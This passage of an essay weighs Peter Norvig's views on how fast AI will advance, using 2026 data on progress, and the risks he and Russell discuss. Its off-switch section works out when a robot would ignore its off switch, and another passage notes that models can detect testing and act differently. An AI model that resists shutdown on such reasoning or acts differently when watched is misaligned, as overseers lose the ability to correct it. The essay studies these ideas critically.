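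and within two years the quantity has, on paper, doubled infinitely many times. No real process could do that, but the curve bends upwards even on log paper until something stops it. So the question is whether the doubling time is getting shorter, and log paper can help to answer it.

Norvig once tried to test whether the present is special. For a talk at a singularity conference, he searched decades of machine-learning papers for phrases like "Unlike other systems, our system" and sorted the claimed breakthroughs by hand. Researchers had claimed many of the same ones 20 years earlier. The search is useful evidence of what researchers consider new, but not of how well their systems perform. Much of the progress since then has come from scaling up known methods, which the search would have missed.

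### When smooth progress has abrupt effects

The 2023 essay has a better argument for gradual progress. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. This suggested that dangerous abilities might also appear without warning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig responded by citing *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), in which Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that these jumps in ability often come from how researchers score the tests.

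The essay's example is a test of arithmetic with five-digit numbers. Small models get every problem wrong, and beyond a certain size models get most of them right, which looks like a sudden new skill. If the test includes shorter numbers and gives partial credit for correct digits, the score rises gradually with size. Suppose that an answer has five digits and that the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p^5:

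| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concluded that general intelligence is continuous and that this casts doubt on the idea that superintelligent abilities could suddenly "emerge". This is sound as a point about forecasting, because somebody who tracks the first column has plenty of warning before the second column reaches 95%.

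But the all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters. An accountant, for example, has no use for a total with four correct digits out of five. Going from 90% to 99% adds nine points in the first column and 36 in the second, and the effect is much stronger for longer tasks. If a job has 100 steps that all have to go right, a system that is 90% reliable at each step almost never finishes it. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but smooth progress in ability can still take a system from useless to useful, or from harmless to dangerous, in a fairly short time.

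### How fast AI improved in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the actual next word)

A model that predicted every token (a word or piece of a word) perfectly would have a loss of zero. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

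The loss is already a logarithm, so the chart is effectively the kind of log plot Norvig recommended, and its line bends sharply. There are several reasons not to read too much into the bend. The steep part covers less than a year at one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of human research produced gains all at once.

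The flat part of the line is also misleading, because the loss leaves out later stages of training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Broader measures also show progress speeding up, but by less. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index, which combines many tests, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that three of four measures sped up and the fourth followed a single straight line.

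Good's argument depends on AI speeding up AI research, and there is now also direct evidence on that. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. They also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. That standard took 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The ratio for the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

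When Jaffe and Sherburn looked at the models' final scores instead, they found a constant doubling time of 14.6 months. As in the Schaeffer problem, the result depends on the choice of measure. A likely reason for the difference is that extra computing raises the score more and more slowly, so a small improvement in score corresponds to a large increase in computing. The computing ratio is probably more relevant to forecasting a takeoff, because laboratories have limited computing for experiments.

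Nobody outside the labs knows how much this has sped up their work as a whole. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, and Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated from this that coding agents alone make its researchers more than twice as productive. METR had access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and much of that could be interpreted in more than one way.

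The evidence from 2026 counts against Norvig's straight line but does not show a hard takeoff. A hard takeoff requires doubling times that keep getting shorter, and so far the data show at most a change from one steady pace to a faster one.

### Slow effects on the economy

Norvig makes a better case on the separate question of whether AI will change society gradually. He told Digital Disruption that US economic output over the past hundred years is a fairly steady line in which the Great Depression and the Second World War stand out but the arrival of office computers doesn't show. He expects AI to affect productivity gradually too, though he sees a case for a faster change. China's economy grew by about 10% a year in the 1990s, he thinks because the country adopted several decades of technology at once, and AI might have a similar effect elsewhere.

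So far AI has had a small effect on the economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Furman (2026) used the US Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Those figures measure spending on AI and leave out any benefit from using it. Furman believes that AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also find small effects on productivity and employment. They add that adoption is growing rapidly, although most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

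This is good evidence that businesses take time to change how they work, but weak evidence against a takeover, since a laboratory could build a dangerous system years before most firms had reorganised around the previous one. Getting used to a technology also does not make it safe, because people may accept one small step after another without ever wanting to stop. Norvig does not apply the argument to employment, where he fears that change will come too fast for people to adapt.

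### Parity among the leading developers

Finally, Norvig told Digital Disruption that the top AI groups had stayed level so far and that he expected this to continue. In the hard takeoff story, by contrast, one team "figures out the magic" and leaves the rest of the world behind. Norvig predicts that "a few winners take most", with room left for smaller models that companies can run on their own premises.

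In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, nostalgebraist uses Epoch AI's index to trace how the lead has passed from one company to another since 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, which put it ahead for a while. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, which put Anthropic in the lead. That looks like a method spreading from one company to another, which fits Norvig's account well. However, the comparison leaves out unreleased models, and OpenAI's chart of pretraining loss includes an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2.

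Parity between the top groups also depends on how fast ability grows. If ability doubles every 14 months, a group that is three months ahead has a system 2^(3/14), or about 1.16, times as capable as its rival's. If ability doubles every three months, the same lead makes its system twice as capable. The gap in ability between the top groups could therefore grow even if the time between them stayed the same.

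Even perfect parity would prevent only one kind of disaster, the domination of other groups by a single one. It would not stop several companies from building systems that none of them can control, and close competition gives each a reason not to slow down. The companies' own scientists have begun to say that they need joint restraint. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) quotes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for "common limits" on pretraining loss and other measures. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. Anthropic's chief science officer responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit,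 but writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Such limits could leave the companies as level as before. Their purpose is to slow all of them down, which would be unnecessary if parity were enough to prevent disaster.

### Norvig's doubts about his own forecasts

In the 2020 interview, Biewald asked Norvig whether he expected a world in which the robot is smarter than its owner in every way, and Norvig said he didn't think so. Biewald pointed out that even a straight line on log paper eventually reaches that point. Norvig could see the argument, but joked that he was older than Biewald and didn't have to predict as many years ahead.

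Norvig said, "I'm very confused about my predictions." If he had to bet, he would bet against the people who forecast big, rapid changes. But when he looked at past predictions, he thought one such forecaster had probably done better than he had, which was a reason to bet the other way. He had not resolved this contradiction. Someone who spoke to him at a 2012 conference later recalled on an internet forum that he thought AGI was probably a few centuries away and that good outcomes could be hard to get. If the recollection is accurate, his estimate of the time until AGI fell from centuries to zero in about eleven years, although part of the change may come from a looser definition of AGI.

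Norvig's claim that change will be gradual is a forecast about timing, so his poor record on timing matters more for that claim than for his arguments about complexity or competition, which it does not refute. He admitted to Digital Disruption that recent progress had surprised him, and said in the same answer that he did not believe in a hard takeoff.

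## The dangers Norvig takes seriously

Norvig doubts that AI will suddenly take over, but he does not think it is safe. In November 2025 he told Digital Disruption that there are "real dangers" and that he expects bad things to happen, although he thinks the good will outweigh the bad. Some of his worries are ordinary, such as job losses. But the textbook he writes with Stuart Russell also discusses human extinction, and both men signed a statement about it in 2023.

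### Risk in the first three editions

The first edition of the textbook, from 1995, has a short section near the end on what would happen if AI succeeded. In *Defining Intelligence*, a conversation for the website Edge, Russell recalls the picture in 1994 as "fairly balanced". It included possibly enormous benefits for mankind and the question of how to control such a system, but he did not yet understand well why control would be hard. He later wrote a book about that problem, *Human Compatible* (2019).

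The second edition (2003) had a section on the ethics and risks of developing AI. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) quotes the third edition's version of 2009 at length. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. The section lists six risks:

1. Automation might cost people their jobs.
2. People might have too much leisure time, or too little.
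3. People might lose their sense of being unique.
4. Somebody might use AI for undesirable ends.
5. It might become unclear who is accountable for what AI systems do.
6. The success of AI might mean the end of the human race.

The first five get a paragraph or two each, and extinction gets three and a half pages. Russell and Norvig ask there whether an AI system is riskier than traditional software, and consider three things that could go wrong:

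- The system misjudges the state of the world. A missile defence system might detect an attack that isn't happening and launch a counterattack that kills billions.
- People give it the wrong utility function, the formula that scores outcomes. If the goal is to minimise human suffering, the best plan is to kill everybody as soon as possible, because humans find ways to suffer even in paradise.
- Its learning function leads it to develop behaviour that nobody intended.

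They call the learning problem the most serious and say it is unique to AI. They then quote Good on the intelligence explosion, including a condition many people leave out. The ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Two papers from 2008 supplied much of the rest. Steve Omohundro had argued that even a harmless-looking chess program could endanger society. Russell and Norvig compare this to AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's suggestion that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, might take over all the Earth's resources to build itself bigger computers. They conclude that any program able to learn and alter itself needs safeguards, however modest its goal. From Yudkowsky they took the idea of Friendly AI, which is designed from the start not to want to harm humans.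 Designers have to assume that their design is flawed and that the system will change as it learns, so a fixed utility function isn't enough. A very powerful AI built in 1800 with the morals of the time would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But an AI that revises its own values might notice that people kill insects partly because insect brains are primitive, and decide that it may kill people for the same reason.

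According to the LessWrong post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence* already names Friendly AI as a concern in its first chapter. In the book's preface, Russell and Norvig thank Omohundro and Yudkowsky for comments, among a few hundred people.

Some of this is hard to reconcile with Norvig's 2015 essay for Edge, which used slavery under the US Constitution as an example of a bad objective that people wrote down without AI. The textbook's example is more worrying because the machine keeps defending the bad objective after people have changed their minds.

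### The fourth edition and fixed objectives

Risk was more central to the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2020, than to earlier editions. The global edition's table of contents lists a section on risks and benefits in the first chapter and one on unknown preferences in the chapter on simple decisions. The chapter on philosophy, ethics and safety has about two pages on whether machines can really think and 19 on ethics.

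The main change is a criticism of what Russell and Norvig call the standard model of AI, building machines to optimise a fixed objective supplied by people. The third edition had treated a badly chosen utility function as one risk among several. Russell goes much further in an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, where he expects the standard model to become untenable in real applications because people can seldom specify an objective completely and correctly. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) gives the minor example of a machine that avoids a moving object even when it is something like a plastic bag in the wind. More capable machines make the problem worse, since they find more ways to score well on an objective that leaves something out.

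The proposed replacement is a beneficial machine, which pursues human objectives while remaining uncertain what they are. It treats what people do as evidence of what they want. If someone tries to switch it off, it infers that it was probably about to do something wrong.

Quanta Magazine associates this approach mostly with Russell, and his other writing supports that. Norvig put his name to it as co-author, but that doesn't mean every sentence is his. When Biewald asked him in 2020 what had changed most in the new edition, he mentioned deep learning, practical advice on matters such as privacy and testing, and the philosophy chapter, but not the case against fixed objectives. The old philosophy chapter was mostly about topics like John Searle's Chinese room, an argument that a program could answer questions in Chinese without understanding a word. The new one, he said, deals with unfairness,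 autonomous weapons and other "much more important issues".

### The off-switch example

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell worked out the argument about the off switch in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot is considering some action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or let its owner decide whether it should go ahead. Suppose it thinks the action's value to the owner is equally likely to be anything between −40 and +60. The expected values are:

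acting at once = (−40 + 60) / 2 = 10

switching off = 0

letting the owner decide = 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

There is a 60% chance that the action is good, and good actions are worth 30 on average. In the other 40% of cases, the owner switches the robot off and nothing happens. So the robot does best by leaving the decision to its owner, even without a separate rule telling it to obey.

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If U is the unknown value of the action, then

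E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of letting the owner choose, and the right side is the value of the robot's best choice without asking. An owner who knows U can always do at least as well as a robot that has to guess.

This assumes that the owner chooses correctly. Suppose instead that the owner makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, whatever the action is worth. A wrong choice wastes a good action or lets through a bad one, and bad actions are worth −20 on average:

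letting the owner decide = 18(1 − e) + e(0.4 × −20) = 18 − 26e

This is better than acting at once only if e is below 8/26, or about 31%. With a less reliable owner, the robot would ignore the switch, believing that this was better for the owner.

The robot's uncertainty matters as much as the owner's judgement. If the robot is sure that the value lies between 5 and 15, the average is still 10, but a perfect owner would always approve, so asking gains nothing. If the owner might refuse by mistake, the robot does better by not asking. That is fine if the robot is right, but if it has wrongly ruled out that the action could be harmful, it will go ahead when the switch is needed. The example shows that a machine can have a reason to accept correction, but someone still has to build one that is uncertain about the right things. Developers who train frontier models by reinforcement learning are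 in that respect still using the standard model.

### Norvig's own version of the problem

Norvig agrees with Russell that choosing the objective is now the hard part. When he joined Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI in 2021, he told the institute that one can think of AI as finding the actions with the highest expected utility in an uncertain world. In his view, the interesting questions used to be about algorithms for doing this. Now that good algorithms exist, he thinks the pressing questions are what to optimise, whose interests that serves, and whether the data leave anyone out.

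Norvig's approach keeps the standard model but asks designers to question the objective more carefully, whereas Russell wants the machine itself to be uncertain about it. Norvig complained in the same interview that AI courses give students a dataset and an objective to maximise, but in real projects they have to define the objective themselves.

Engineers can use his approach today, on systems that have nothing to do with superintelligence. It also covers failures that build up slowly. Norvig told Biewald about a recurring problem at Google, where one team starts using another team's data and everything works. The other team then makes small changes to suit its own product, and six months later the first team's results are getting a little worse every day and nobody knows why. Sometimes the other team doesn't know that anyone else is using its data. He said that engineers lack good tools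 for noticing such drift.

But asking designers to think harder does not help much once a system acts in situations they did not foresee. The 2009 textbook had already raised this objection to fixed utility functions. Norvig's remedy and Russell's are compatible, and a machine that asks for correction would need people who have thought about what to tell it.

### The extinction statement

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety wrote in its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Norvig signed it and is listed among the AI scientists as "Education Fellow, Stanford University". Russell signed too, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) singles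 out Russell and Norvig as having written the standard AI textbook, and reports that the organisers verified signatures by email or personal contact.

The organisers kept the statement short to help people voice concerns they found difficult to raise, and to show how many experts shared them. Its brevity made it easy to sign, but also means that a signature reveals little about the signer's reasons. The page lists names and positions without individual explanations.

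Anyone who signs agrees that the risk of extinction from AI is real enough to be worth reducing, and that this work should rank with work on pandemics and nuclear war. Signing does not commit anyone to a probability. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could sign sincerely, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The sentence also doesn't mention a date, a hard takeoff, or machines with goals of their own, so a signer might be thinking of terrorists who use AI to design a virus. It proposes no policy, so people who want to halt AI development and people who run AI companies could both agree to it. The signers endorsed only the sentence, not the press release's stronger headline, which puts the risk "on scale with nuclear war".

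Norvig could therefore sign without giving up his doubts about a sudden takeover. But he can't consistently dismiss extinction as science fiction, and he doesn't. He told Digital Disruption about a meeting where economists and AI researchers predicted economic growth about 20 years ahead. The median answer was about 10%, and answers ranged from 1,000% to the complete destruction of civilisation. He called these "wide error bars".

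### Jobs and inequality

Norvig expects there will still be plenty of jobs, but he worries about the speed of change. Most Americans were once farmers and now only a few percent are, but that took generations, so a farmer could watch his children go to college and take jobs in the city. Someone who loses one job after another within a few years has a much harder time, so the economy could grow while everybody feels worse.

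Norvig compares a full-time job to insurance. A worker might produce more value by splitting the week between several companies, but gives up some of that value in return for steady pay from one employer. If AI makes jobs less stable, he thinks people will need some other insurance, perhaps guilds or a universal basic income, though he doesn't know which would be best.

In November 2025 Norvig thought AI had so far had little to do with the weak job market. His students at Stanford were getting one job offer where they used to get ten, and he blamed this mostly on companies hiring too many people during the pandemic. The students all found jobs eventually, though it took longer. Federal Reserve economists reported in 2026 that AI had a small effect on employment, which fits his view.

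He did see effects on a small scale. Someone had told him about a company that used to employ an artist for logos and slides and no longer does. Norvig compares this to the typists who filled offices in the 1950s, whose work most people now do themselves. His students faced slow hiring, while he fears repeated layoffs, and the two problems need different remedies. Unemployment insurance generally pays people who have lost a job, so it does little for a graduate who cannot find a first one.

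Norvig's argument about inequality applies to all digital technology. Making another copy of a program costs almost nothing, so whoever owns the best one can serve everybody, and wealth ends up with a few people. He thinks automation lets companies capture more of the value, and that society has to work out who deserves credit for that value. He mentioned copyright disputes as one place where this is happening, but wasn't sure copyright was the right thing to worry about.

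### Misinformation and bad actors

Norvig is less worried about misinformation than many people are. He says that cheap labour can already produce any amount of junk, and that the hard part is building networks that spread it. He calls AI "just another tool that the bad guys can use". This argument is reasonable for junk that everyone receives in the same form, but weaker for persuasion in private conversation, where a chatbot can answer each person's objections and needs no network of fake accounts to pass the message on.

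Norvig is more concerned that technology lets small groups do great harm. Fifty years ago, a country that wanted to impose its will needed an aircraft carrier group, but now a much cheaper set of drones can be as effective. Developers train chatbots to refuse to help make a pathogen that would kill a billion people, but users can get around this with open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Norvig took some comfort from research by Anthropic and others, which suggested that the most important information was not publicly available, so the models did not have it either. But he could imagine a future model using its general knowledge of biochemistry to work out some promising ideas, even if it didn't know the answer.

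That last possibility is serious. It requires only the gradual progress that Norvig himself predicts and one person who wants to use it, not a hard takeoff or a machine with its own goals.

### Who should check AI systems

Norvig doesn't want to leave safety to governments, which he thinks react too slowly. He believes existing law covers most cases because it usually punishes the harm rather than the method. For example, murder is illegal whatever the weapon, although using a gun can change the nature of the crime. He teaches a class at Stanford HAI, which has run a boot camp on AI for congressional aides and aims to design AI that augments people rather than replaces them.

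His other remedies rely on companies, engineers and independent testers.

In Norvig's experience, company policies work well, and teams at large AI companies do drop ideas that the policies forbid. He helped write Google's AI principles, but when another group wanted to write its own, he told them, "I don't think we need this". He told Biewald that principles for AI in general tend to be vague. He would rather have general codes for all engineers, plus specific rules on issues such as how a company may use face recognition.

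Norvig's friends at Google complain to him that a launch now takes five times as long because of reviews. He asks how many more users a product reaches on its first day. They say about 100 times as many, and he points out that the process has therefore become 20 times more efficient per user. The same figures can also be used to argue for more review, since a mistake reaches about 100 times as many people on the first day.

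Norvig also suggests certifying software engineers. People need a qualification to call themselves civil engineers and build bridges, but anybody can release software. He doesn't want to slow the whole industry down, so he would require certification only for work on models above a certain level of power.

Norvig's model for independent testing is Underwriters Laboratories, whose AI safety board he has joined. When electricity was new, the public feared that it would kill everybody. Underwriters Laboratories tested appliances and put a sticker on the safe ones. Consumers trusted the sticker, and companies volunteered for testing because it helped them sell their products. Norvig thinks such nonprofits can move faster than a regulator.

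The comparison has two weaknesses. A toaster behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the kitchen, but recent language models can often detect when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Buyers also look for the safety sticker on a toaster because a dangerous one could hurt them, but if a model helps someone make a pathogen, most of the victims will never have been its customers. Voluntary testing therefore works much less well for the misuse that worries Norvig most than for products that might hurt their users.

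### Open models and cyber defence

None of these checks applies to someone who downloads a model and runs it at home. For that reason, Norvig used to be hesitant about open models, and thought it might be good if somebody logged queries about doing something terrible. He has since changed his mind. He told Digital Disruption that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had strongly opposed open models but now says it is too late because bad actors already have them, so everyone else might as well enjoy the benefits. Norvig agrees that "there's nothing you can do about that now".

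Norvig also said on *Episode 296* of the unSILOed Podcast that companies do better commercially by taking part in open source than by competing with it. He once worked at Sun Microsystems, which had its own version of Unix but could not keep up with the community that developed Linux, and he expects the same in AI.

Schmidt's argument is correct about models that are already public, since nobody can recall them. But if a future model could design the pathogen that Norvig imagines, its developer could still choose whether to release the weights, and being too late to recall earlier models would be no reason to release this one.

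Open models are in circulation, so Norvig puts his hope in better defences. Attackers succeed because software is full of security holes, and large systems are too complex for a person to understand. An AI system might read a million lines of code, find the holes and explain how to fix them. Security experts have told him that AI may help defenders more than attackers.

Norvig says that the software industry has so far accepted losses from theft and extortion so that it could move fast, and that more powerful attacks may be a reason to build systems to a higher standard. AI could help most before a product is released, when developers can fix security flaws that attackers haven't had a chance to exploit.

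Software already in use is harder to protect. An attacker with an open model can run the same search and may need only one security hole, while defenders have to find the holes, write patches and persuade users to install them.
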